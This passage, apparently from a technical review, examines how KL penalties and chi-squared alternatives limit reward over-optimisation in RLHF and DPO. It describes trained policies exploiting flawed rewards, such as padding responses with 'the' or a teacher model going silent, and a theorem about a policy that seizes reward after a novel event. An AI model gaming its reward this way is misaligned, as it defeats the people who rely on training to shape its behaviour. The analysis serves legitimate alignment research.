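| Penalised optimum, β = 1 | 33% | 59% | 8% | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Unpenalised run, stopped early | 17% | 83% | 0.08% | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The penalised optimum has a higher proxy reward than the early-stopped policy because no policy at that divergence can have more. Its true reward is lower because part of its gain comes from C. If C's true reward were also 5, the penalised optimum would have the higher true reward, at 1.00 compared with 0.83. Which policy is better depends on whether the rare, high-scoring responses are good. Early stopping only postpones the problem, because the unpenalised run would eventually move to C if it continued.

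Real training falls between these two cases. A language model's parameters affect many responses at once, the gradient comes from a limited number of samples, and a run with a penalty may end before it converges. Plotting checkpoints compares the paths that training took, so comparing the objectives themselves requires converged runs.

### How far PPO and GRPO fall below the best frontier

Monteiro Paes and colleagues combined both kinds of plot when they compared training algorithms with the best attainable frontier. They drew the frontier from the exact optimum for each β between 0.01 and 10. Best-of-n supplied one point for each n, up to 10,000, and PPO and GRPO supplied checkpoints from selected runs in a search over settings. The largest gains in reward within the range of KL divergence they covered, up to 9.14 nats for safety and 7.96 for summarisation, were:

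| Method | Safety, 7-billion-parameter model | Summarisation, 1-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO, best run in the search | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO, best run in the search | 2.084 | 0.214 |

Best-of-n obtained about 99 per cent of the possible gain on both safety and summarisation. GRPO obtained 77 and 73 per cent respectively, and PPO obtained 75 and 55 per cent. The two best PPO runs on summarisation were so noisy that the team instead plotted a smoother run, which reached only 0.187.

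These results limit what Gao and colleagues' test can show. A PPO frontier depends on the algorithm and its settings as well as the objective, so the overlap in one PPO set-up does not establish whether the penalty would help a better optimiser.

In the search by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, summarisation runs with GRPO gained 0.249 to 0.282 when β was between 0.03 and 0.1, and 0.175 to 0.225 when β was 0.001 or less, although other settings varied too. On the safety task, β made little difference, but it ranged only from 0.003 to 0.02. The summarisation pattern is consistent with the higher proxy reward per nat that Gao and colleagues saw in their penalised runs, but it is not evidence about gold reward.

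### Why KL cannot rank different optimisers

Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n improved the gold reward and then damaged it faster per nat of KL divergence than PPO did, so its lead does not mean that it over-optimises less. They attribute the difference to how the two methods search. Best-of-n chooses among responses that the original policy already produces, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In PPO, every update starts from the previous policy, and the changes accumulate.

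Some of those changes may not affect reward. Suppose the reference policy begins each answer with one of 20 equally common stock phrases, and training happens to settle on one of them. That adds log 20, or 3.0 nats, to the KL divergence from the reference policy, even if the choice of phrase affects neither the proxy model's score nor the gold model's. Another algorithm could reach the same 3 nats by improving its answers, or by exploiting the reward model.

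Gao and colleagues therefore also plotted gold reward against proxy reward, which both methods directly optimise. PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike on this plot. PPO initially needed a larger increase in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward then peaked higher.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results can also get worse as the policy moves away from the reference. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tried seven values of β with each of three loss functions. In place of the gold reward, they used the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the resulting summaries to those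 in the dataset.

All three losses depend on the same margin, m, which is the log density ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, all multiplied by β.

- DPO: −log σ(m)
- IPO (identity preference optimisation): (m − 1)²
- SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration): max(0, 1 − m)

The DPO loss keeps falling as m grows. The SLiC loss reaches zero at m = 1, and beyond that point a preference pair no longer contributes to the gradient. The IPO loss rises again once m exceeds 1, so training pushes m back towards 1.

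With DPO, IPO and SLiC, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. IPO was less prone to the decline and generally ended at a lower divergence for the same β, while DPO and SLiC performed similarly. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference model and over-optimised almost immediately, whereas the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

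Rafailov and colleagues plotted the frontier first from the final policy for each β and then with four intermediate checkpoints added, and the hump appeared in both plots. Runs with a small β, which permits more divergence, reached their best win rate after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. Stopping early would have helped these runs, but it was hard to tell when to stop from the training statistics, because within each model size neither the loss nor the accuracy on labelled pairs was clearly related to the win rate.

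Response length also explained more of the variation in the log density ratio under smaller KL budgets. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features such as length. Adding a correction for length changed the frontier but did not prevent over-optimisation. The formula in the square root of KL that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described the win rates well, although a quadratic in the same variable had a similar error.

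### Recipes that drop the penalty

Since then, many developers have dropped the KL penalty when training on answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes modern practice as a small fixed β or, in many recipes for reasoning models, no KL term. He considers checked rewards much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models, so the penalty is less useful and the slower learning it causes matters more. As an example of a healthy run, he shows OLMo 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, training with β = 0. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbs while the divergence from the reference rises and then fluctuates.

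DAPO, a widely used 2025 refinement of GRPO, removes the KL penalty. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same year, kept a small one, with β = 0.001 according to *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *ARMOR* follows DeepSeek-R1 in regularly resetting the reference model, so the penalty limits the pace of training more than the final distance from the starting model.

In the 2026 recipes that Lambert surveys, the penalty is disappearing from the training of agents, models that use tools over many steps. The GLM-5 team dropped it "to accelerate RL improvement", and the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. TMax, which Lambert co-wrote, is a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. In its experiments, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe uses β = 0.

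These teams still restrain the policy, but they measure its movement from the model that generated the training text rather than from the starting model. An agent may take 20 or more turns to finish a task, and by then the model being trained can differ from the one that generated the early turns. The generation and training software may also compute slightly different probabilities. In TMax, training was stable below 5 turns and became less stable past 10. Newer methods therefore leave a token out of the update if its probability differs too much between generation and training. Like PPO's implicit penalty, this limits recent movement but sets no fixed limit on the total distance from the starting model.

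Training on the policy's own responses may by itself somewhat limit how far the policy moves from the original model. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach one close to the original in KL divergence. A run without a KL penalty (β = 0) may therefore stay closer to its starting point than expected.

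### Late collapse on checked answers

Longer training can stop helping even when the checker is correct. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and found that accuracy on its training problems kept rising after accuracy on a separate test began to fall. They call this over-optimisation, but it resembles overfitting more closely, because the same kind of reward applies to both sets of problems.

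The team tested the penalty by resuming training from the best checkpoint, just before the decline, with different values of β. The same checkpoint served as the reference. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, averaged over 32 responses to each question. Without a penalty, accuracy fell immediately. With β between 0.001 and 0.1, it fell later, after a brief improvement at β = 0.1. At β = 1, it stayed stable but stopped improving. Using the original base model as the reference instead made performance deteriorate rapidly.

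For this model, the usual penalties therefore offered little benefit beyond early stopping. A developer who kept the best checkpoint and ended the run would have missed only a brief improvement.

Huang and colleagues blame the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty stays small when the policy stops giving responses that the reference often gives. If the reference solves a problem in ten equally common ways and the policy keeps only one, the divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats. With the two policies swapped in the formula, it would be infinite. After 100 further steps of training, a larger β had sharply reduced the usual divergence but reduced the swapped one much less.

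This explanation is less certain than the collapse itself. The main runs put the variance-reduced estimate in the loss, and Tang and Munos showed that, at each token, its gradient is that of the KL divergence with the two policies swapped. Such a penalty should already discourage the policy from dropping tokens the reference policy might choose, at least at the points in a response that the policy still reaches. Huang and colleagues observed the same trade-off with the squared estimate, so the collapse does not depend on which of the two estimates the software uses.

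An alternative, ARMOR, replaces the penalty with examples from the reference policy. For each problem, it includes one reference response in the training group, but only if the answer is correct. Training on this "anchor" keeps reinforcing a solution that the policy might otherwise forget. Allowing incorrect anchors made training less stable, because learning from them drove the policy away from the reference.

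ARMOR also changes the limit on each update. DAPO normally stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it exceeds (1 + ε) times the old probability. ARMOR applies that limit to a mixture of the policy and the reference, with weight α on the policy, which raises the limit to

(1 + ε) × old probability + ε × (1 − α)/α × reference probability

With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.5, a token with an old probability of 0.10 and a reference probability of 0.30 could rise to 0.18 in one update, compared with 0.12 under the usual rule. The policy can therefore learn faster from correct solutions that are likely under the reference. The lower limit moves down by the same amount, so the policy can also reduce the probability of the reference's mistakes more quickly.

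Huang and colleagues report that ARMOR prevented the decline and improved results on AIME and AMC, another mathematics competition, for two Qwen models and two training algorithms. The experiments used problems with checkable answers, so they do not show whether anchors would also help against a flawed learned reward. A response that the reward model wrongly scores highly could pass the filter and become an anchor.

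### Image generators

Reward exploitation is easier to see in images. *iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari et al., 2026) shows that training with DDPO, a policy-gradient method for image generators, makes images more cartoonish and over-saturated as the reward rises. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee et al., 2025) tests a KL-based remedy, SQDF, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which produces an image by removing noise in many small steps. SQDF penalises divergence from the original model at each step. Kang and colleagues trained the model to raise either an aesthetic score or a predicted human-preference score, and separately measured whether the images still matched their prompts and remained varied. ReFL and DRaFT, two unpenalised methods that follow the reward's gradient, achieved high aesthetic scores, but their images became much less varied and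 matched their prompts much less well. Kang and colleagues report that SQDF achieved higher target rewards while preserving diversity. SQDF also gives less weight to the early steps, uses a second model to predict the finished image and reuses stored samples, so the penalty alone may not account for the improvement.

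## When can a policy exploit the reward while its KL divergence stays small?

A KL penalty depends only on how much the policy's probabilities differ from the reference policy's. If a response is rare but its score is high enough, making it slightly more common can greatly raise the average proxy reward while hardly changing the KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this can happen depends on the tail of the reward model's errors, or how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger.

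### A power-law tail and an exponential tail

Suppose that, under the reference policy, the reward model overrates a response by more than M points with probability 1/M². An error of more than a million points then has a probability of 1 in 10¹². Now let a policy move 0.1 per cent of its probability to such responses and otherwise behave like the reference. Each of them adds at least a million points, so the average proxy reward rises by about 1,000 or more. The KL divergence is

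0.001 × log(0.001 / 10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × log(0.999) = 0.0207 − 0.0010 = 0.0197 nats.

The policy is now a billion times as likely to give the overrated responses, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02, because it averages the logarithm of that ratio, 20.7, over all responses and only one in a thousand is overrated. A chi-squared penalty would be about a million for the same change. The other 999 in every thousand responses are as good as before, so the policy has gained 1,000 points of proxy reward with almost no change in quality.

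Going further into the tail makes the exploit cheaper still:

| Size of error | Reference probability | Policy's probability | Gain in proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 0.000027 |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 10²⁴ | 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 0.000040 |

If the reward has a power-law tail under the reference policy, no value of the KL penalty weight β prevents a policy from exploiting the reward while its KL divergence stays small. The formula for the optimal penalised policy divides by the average of exp(reward/β) under the reference policy. With a power-law tail that average is infinite, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

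With an exponential tail, errors above M have probability exp(−M). Moving 0.1 per cent of the policy's probability to errors above a million still adds about 1,000 points, but the KL divergence is now about 1,000 nats. Spreading the change over smaller errors barely reduces this, because the minimum KL divergence for a gain of g points is g − log(1 + g) nats, or 993 nats for 1,000 points. A KL divergence of 0.02 nats, which was enough to gain 1,000 points under the power law, allows a gain of only about 0.21 points here, so keeping the divergence small does limit the gain.

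### What the theorem assumes

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that the probability of exceeding x, multiplied by exp(tx), grows without limit for every positive t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues' result for language models assumes that the reward depends only on the finished response, and that the proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the reference policy. Then, for any reward level and any KL limit above zero, some policy within that limit has an average proxy reward above that level. If the true reward is light-tailed under the reference policy, its average can rise only slightly, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does. Some policies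 can therefore reach arbitrarily high proxy reward while their true reward is no higher than the reference policy's. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", meaning that optimisation does not improve the true reward, not that the policy does something disastrous.

This half of the theory requires the true reward to be light-tailed, but the error need not be independent of it. If very good responses are enormously better than ordinary ones, some of the extreme scores may be accurate, and the theorem then guarantees nothing about quality.

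### When a weaker penalty does help

Kwa and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the average true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls towards zero. This holds if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, the true reward has no upper limit, and the proxy reward has a continuous distribution.

The reason is that the error changes the optimal policy only through the extra factor exp(error/β). If the error is independent of the true reward, this factor favours good and bad responses equally. The policy ends up with the same distribution of true rewards as it would if it had trained on the true reward with the same β. Some of the KL divergence goes on raising the error, which is wasteful but harmless. For example, if both quantities have a standard normal distribution, each rises by 1/β on average, at a total cost of 1/β² nats.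 At β = 0.5 the proxy reward rises by 4 points, of which 2 are real, and the policy moves 4 nats. (An exactly exponential tail is a borderline case. It counts as light, but the optimum exists only while β stays above a certain value.)

Independence is a strong assumption, and weaker versions that sound reasonable are not enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true reward, but only mediocre responses have any error. Strong optimisation then favours mediocre responses, because error can inflate only their scores, and the true reward stops growing.

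Commenters on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier forum post about the result, disagreed over what happens when error and true reward are not independent. One argued that the outcome then depends mostly on how good the most overrated responses are, and that this is a reason not to train against a fixed, heavy-tailed reward at all. Another, who expected both error and true reward to be extremely heavy-tailed, replied that without independence "we can predict effectively nothing".

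### Would training find these policies?

The theorem implies that exploiting policies exist near the reference, but training may not reach them. In a million samples, a response with probability 10⁻¹² has only about a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, and so of being reinforced. Kwa and colleagues expect that, under an ordinary penalty with a fixed β, the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow, and the true reward might grow with them.

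They consider the failure more likely when the developer caps the KL divergence or adjusts β to hold it at a target. Under a cap, the policy can raise its proxy reward by making its exploits more extreme, but it then has to reduce the divergence elsewhere. It can do so by using the exploits less often or by giving up some genuine quality. Once the exploits supply most of the reward, giving up quality loses much less proxy reward than using the exploits less often.

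To test whether training could follow such a path, the team ran PPO on Pythia 1B, a small open language model. The proxy reward was the score from a reward model of the same size, treated as the true reward, plus an artificial, heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The program adjusted β to target a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later it filled its responses with the word, and the proxy reward passed one billion. The policy didn't have to find an extremely rare response by chance, because it could raise the reward gradually by using "the" more often. However, the team designed the error to be exploitable and notes that clipping the reward would have prevented the result.

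Best-of-n avoids the problem of search because it picks the highest-scoring of n samples. Kwa and colleagues simulated it with n up to 65,536, drawing true rewards and independent errors from various distributions. With normal errors, the selected sample's true reward kept rising with n. With heavy-tailed errors, either lognormal or from Student's t-distribution, it rose and then began to fall in all six combinations of reward and error distributions, usually once n reached 100 to 1,000. With Lévy-distributed errors, whose tail is even heavier, selection never clearly improved the true reward. Heavy-tailed errors are therefore a problem for optimisation in general, even without a KL penalty.

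### Measuring the tails of real reward models

Measuring the error directly requires knowing the true reward, so Kwa and colleagues measured the proxy reward instead. If the proxy reward is light-tailed, the error probably is too, since a heavy tail in the error would make the proxy reward heavy-tailed unless a heavy tail in the true reward cancelled it.

They examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 shorter texts from Llama 2 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values in a sample to estimate how heavy the tail is. The Pythia-based model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens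 were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Llama texts are the more relevant test because a reference policy in RLHF generates sentences, not random tokens.

Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the team also searched for high-scoring inputs with accelerated coordinate gradient (ACG), a method for finding adversarial text. The best input scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that gave this response 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference and raise the average score by about 0.02. Choosing the higher-scoring ordinary responses would raise the average far more at the same KL divergence.

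These measurements count against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, though not conclusively. A sample of 16,000 gives little information about responses with a probability of one in a billion, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs. The shape of the tail also varies between prompts. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, applied a Hill estimator separately to 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses each, and found estimates ranging from light to heavy. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1, and by a heavy tail they mean that many responses score close to the maximum, so their result isn't evidence of unlimited errors. It does suggest that pooling many prompts can hide large differences between them.

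If real errors are light-tailed, something other than heavy tails must explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely cause is dependence between error and true reward, because the features that earn undeserved points also make responses worse. Response C in the earlier three-response example illustrates this, since its error is only 6 points but it is also the worst response. Heavy tails are enough to make a KL penalty useless, but ordinary over-optimisation doesn't require them.

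### A reference policy far from the labelled data

Staying near the reference policy keeps the reward reliable only if the reward model was trained on labelled responses that resemble that policy's own. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the labelled responses generally come from other sources, and that a KL penalty does not correct for this difference.

In their dialogue experiment, a 52-billion-parameter language model had written the responses in the preference data, while the policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model. They first fine-tuned the policy on preferred responses from the dataset, which narrows the gap between the reward model's training data and the text it scores but doesn't guarantee that the policy makes the same mistakes as the larger model. The gap was wider in one summarisation task, where they trained the reward model on ANLI, a dataset about whether one passage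 of text supports another, and then used it to score news summaries for factual consistency.

The KL divergence from the data splits into two parts:

KL(π ‖ data) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) + average over y drawn from π of log [ π_ref(y | x) / data(y | x) ]

Here data(y | x) is the probability of a response in the process that produced the labelled examples. The penalty limits only the first part. The second can be large even when the policy hasn't moved, and it grows if training favours responses that the reference produces more often than that process did.

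A style of answer might make up 10 per cent of the reference policy's responses but only 0.01 per cent of the labelled data. The reward model has then seen almost no examples of that style, so its scores for it are largely guesswork. If it overrates the style and training raises the style's share to 50 per cent, the policy's KL divergence is 0.51 nats from the reference but 3.91 nats from the data. Developers usually measure only the divergence from the reference, so the run would look cautious to them.

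Increasing β can't fix this, because even an infinite penalty would only return the policy to the reference, which is 0.60 nats from the data. Collecting labels on the reference policy's responses would remove the initial mismatch. Labelling the current policy's responses during training, as Wolf and colleagues did, also deals with the drift that follows.

### A reference that imitates trusted people

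*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem with the reference policy itself. A developer may want the trained model to avoid anything a trusted group of people would never do. But the reference policy is only a learned imitation of those people, and a good imitator has to allow for behaviour it hasn't seen.

A policy can be close to an imitator and still be far from the people it was trained to imitate, even if the imitator is close to them. Suppose the people never press a certain button, but the imitator gives pressing it a probability of 1 per cent because its training data can't rule it out. The KL divergence of the people from the imitator is −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, so the imitator is excellent by the standard used to train it. A policy identical to the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an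 infinite one from the people, because it sometimes presses the button.

The main theorem extends this argument to an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. This is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical model of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any program that predicts the people well. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and afterwards predicts actions that achieve nearly the highest possible reward.
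2. The second program is longer by the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward and the desired reward level, plus a constant. Call the total Δ. Its initial weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the first.
3. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data from before the event can change their relative weight.
4. When the event happens, the imitator still gives at least a 2^−Δ share of its belief to the reward-seeking behaviour. A policy can adopt that behaviour at a cost of at most Δ bits, or 0.69 × Δ nats.

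A policy can exploit the reward while its KL divergence stays small if the reward and some event that has not yet happened are both simple to describe. This is true however well the people in the training data behaved. The policy can imitate them until the event occurs and use its KL allowance only then. More training data helps very little because, although it rules out events that have already happened, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

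The theorem describes a policy that can find and carry out a nearly optimal plan, which current systems may be unable to do. The theorem also matters only if nearly maximal reward is bad. Cohen and colleagues base that assumption on earlier arguments that a policy achieving such reward would seize control of it. They don't conclude that KL divergence is the wrong measure, because limiting total variation distance, another common measure, performs worse even when the reference imitates the people perfectly.

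### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of the effect in a real language model. They used PPO to train a policy that played a teacher in conversation with a student. The student was Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, without further fine-tuning. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the teacher a reward from 0 to 1 based on how positive the reply was. The same Mixtral model was also the reference policy.

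A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. Either the teacher found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became too small to matter, or the penalty was so large that the teacher learned nothing. The team therefore built a policy with a total KL budget for each conversation of 256 tokens. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because its policy had learned too little.

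With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and silence fits many more replies into the same number of tokens. Much of the KL divergence came from the first few empty turns. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent like this only some of the time.

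GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts from the different teachers and judged the untrained model better than the 20-nat policy in 88.7 per cent of comparisons and better than the 10-nat policy in 84.7 per cent. Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversation without changing the total KL budget, which lowered the average divergence per token. Empty turns remained about as frequent with the 10-nat budget and became more frequent with the 20-nat budget. A policy can therefore change its behaviour completely while its KL divergence per token stays low, if the divergence arises mainly when it switches to the new behaviour and continuing that behaviour adds little.

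It is harder to establish whether people would behave this way. Exp(10) is about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. If they are right, the policy's KL divergence from human behaviour was more than 10 nats, while its divergence from the model stayed within 10 nats. But this is a guess about Mixtral's training data, which they didn't inspect, and web text may contain more blank or broken transcripts than they assume. They also acknowledge that the experiment leaves part of the theory untested, because silence is simple for reasons other than the high reward it earns.

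### Bounded rewards and a more cautious reference

Limiting the reward for each response removes catastrophic Goodhart in Kwa and colleagues' sense, because a bounded reward can't have a heavy tail. In the power-law example, if the developer clips errors at 10 points, moving 0.1 per cent of the policy's probability adds only about 0.01 points. Applying a bounded function to the average reward instead makes the problem worse, because once the average is high enough, the policy can improve its objective only by reducing its KL divergence, which returns the true reward to its starting level.

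Clipping removes useful information when large differences in reward are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks, where a few huge gains and losses determine the overall result. Clipping the reward would remove the agent's incentive to pursue those gains or avoid those losses. For ordinary chat responses this loss probably matters less, but clipping still doesn't correct the ranking. Response C would remain overrated if the developer clipped its score from 5 to 2.

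Bounding the rewards also fails to solve the problem that Cohen and colleagues describe. Their theorem already assumes a total reward between 0 and 1, and each reward in their experiment was also between 0 and 1. They propose changing the reference policy instead. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns. If one of these models assigns zero probability to pressing the button, so does the imitator, and any policy that might press it has an infinite KL divergence from the imitator. As long as the set includes the correct model, which holds with high probability under suitable settings, a policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the people.

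The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. It should ask less often over time, but it may never stop. No one has found a practical way to build such an imitator for a language model. An ensemble of imitators might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that its members cover all the relevant possibilities.

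## Which distances restrain the policy more strictly than KL?

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so it rises slowly when a policy makes a rare response common. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = average over y drawn from π of [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] − 1

The chi-squared divergence also equals the average of (density ratio − 1)² over the reference policy's responses, so it is zero only when the two policies match. In the earlier example, the policy gives two responses with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, while the reference gives each 50 per cent, so the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2. The chi-squared divergence is 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 − 1 = 0.64, and the KL divergence is 0.368 nats. The gap is much wider when the policy favours responses that are rare under the reference policy. If a policy always gives a response that the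 reference gives once in 1,000 times, the KL divergence is 6.9 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 999.

The KL divergence never exceeds log(1 + χ²), so limiting the chi-squared divergence also limits KL. A limit on KL still allows the chi-squared divergence to be enormous, even when KL is close to zero.

### A density ratio that grows linearly

With a chi-squared penalty, the policy has to maximise

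average over y drawn from π of r(x, y) − (β/2) × χ²(π ‖ π_ref)

Adding a small amount of probability to a response raises the first term by that amount times its reward, and raises the penalty by that amount times β times its density ratio. At the optimum, reward minus β times the density ratio must therefore be the same for every response that the policy still gives. Otherwise, shifting probability between two of them would improve the objective. If the policy keeps every response, this condition gives

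π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) = 1 + (r(x, y) − r̄(x)) / β

where r̄(x) is the average reward under the reference policy. If the right-hand side is negative for some response, the optimum drops that response entirely, and a different constant replaces r̄(x) so that the remaining probabilities sum to one.

Under a chi-squared penalty, each extra point of reward adds 1/β to the density ratio, whereas under a KL penalty it multiplies the ratio by exp(1/β). With the chi-squared penalty at β = 0.5, a response that scores 5 points above average becomes 11 times as likely as before. A KL penalty with the same β would multiply its probability relative to an average-scoring response by about 22,000.

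In the three-response example, where the proxy badly overrates the rare response C, the chi-squared optimum is:

| β | A | B | C | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 52% | 0.3% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 36% | 64% | 0.6% | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 87% | 1.0% | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 0% | 99% | 1.2% | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 96% | 4.2% | 1.17 | 0.92 |
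| 0.01 | 0% | 60% | 40% | 2.61 | 0.20 |

With the chi-squared penalty, the true reward peaks at about 0.98, compared with 0.54 for the best KL penalty. At β = 0.5 the chi-squared optimum is 0.52 nats from the reference in KL divergence, and the KL optimum at that same distance has a true reward of only 0.48, so the improvement does not come from staying closer to the reference. The choice of β also matters less with chi-squared. The true reward falls below its starting level once β drops to about two-thirds of its best value with the KL penalty, but only once it drops to about one-thirtieth with chi-squared.

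The example favours chi-squared because its only rare response is bad. The chi-squared penalty would restrict C just as much if C's score were accurate. If C's true reward were also 5, the expected true reward at β = 0.5 would be 0.93 for the chi-squared optimum and 4.42 for the KL optimum.

In the earlier power-law example, the chi-squared divergence of about one million would carry a penalty of about 250,000 points at β = 0.5, far more than the 1,000 points the policy gained. However, chi-squared can cap the gain in average reward only if the reward has finite variance under the reference policy, because the largest possible gain is the standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. The variance in the power-law example is barely infinite, so a policy could in principle still gain 1,000 points at a chi-squared divergence of 1, but it would need errors of about exp(500,000)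 points, on responses far too improbable for training ever to find.

### One changed term in DPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build this penalty into direct preference optimisation. With ρ₁ and ρ₀ for the density ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, their loss for one labelled pair is

−log σ( β φ(ρ₁) − β φ(ρ₀) ), where φ(ρ) = ρ + log ρ

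In DPO, φ(ρ) is log ρ. The new method, χPO, adds the density ratio ρ to this. It also clips the difference inside σ because the ratios can become very large.

The logarithm has to stay because DPO works by inferring a reward from the policy's probabilities. A pure chi-squared penalty can reduce a response's probability to zero, as happens to A at β = 0.4, and a zero reveals only that the reward was below some threshold. Adding a KL penalty keeps every probability positive. χPO therefore corresponds to a mixed objective:

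average reward − (β/2) × χ²(π ‖ π_ref) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

For large density ratios, φ(ρ) is close to ρ, so the chi-squared part restrains responses that become much more common. For small ratios, φ(ρ) is close to log ρ, so the KL part keeps the probabilities of responses from falling to zero. At β = 0.5, the mixed penalty gives A, B and C probabilities of 35, 64 and 0.8 per cent. Huang and colleagues show that the KL part can have any positive weight up to β without changing their theoretical guarantee.

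### Why one well-covered policy is enough

That guarantee concerns coverage, or how well the labelled responses represent another policy's responses. Huang and colleagues measure coverage with the average density ratio under that policy, which equals 1 + χ² and is low when coverage is good. In the three-response example, the value is 2.5 for a policy that always gives B and 1,000 for one that always gives C.

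Suppose that the labelled responses come from the reference policy, and that the fitted reward has a root-mean-square error of ε on them. The argument then has three steps:

1. Under any other policy π, the average error is at most ε × √(1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref)). This follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product.
2. Training may choose a policy whose reward the model overestimates by that much. But the penalty grows in proportion to χ², and the possible error only in proportion to its square root. The penalty therefore overtakes the error, and the uncompensated part is at most about ε + ε²/β, whichever policy training chooses.
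3. A good policy that training should have found also incurs the penalty, and the model may underestimate its reward. Both effects depend only on that policy's own coverage.

With a suitable β, χPO's shortfall against any chosen policy is therefore roughly proportional to √(coverage value / number of comparisons). To do nearly as well as a policy that always gives B, χPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to 2.5, even though the data hardly cover C. The corresponding bound for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent, so here the number required would be proportional to 1,000. A KL penalty can't replace chi-squared in the second step, because the possible error can be huge even when the KL divergence is tiny.

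Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses and n labelled pairs. A safe response makes up half of the reference policy's output and has a reward of 0.5. Two others each have a probability of 1/(2n), so the data may contain neither, and a worthless fourth response makes up the rest. One of the two rare responses has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the fitted reward model may swap them. If it does, with n = 1,000 and β of about 0.07, a KL-penalised policy gives the wrong rare response about half its probability. The mixed penalty gives it about 0.4 per cent and leaves nearly all the rest on the safe response. A larger β would prevent the KL policy's failure here, but Huang and colleagues also give a more elaborate construction in which no β does.

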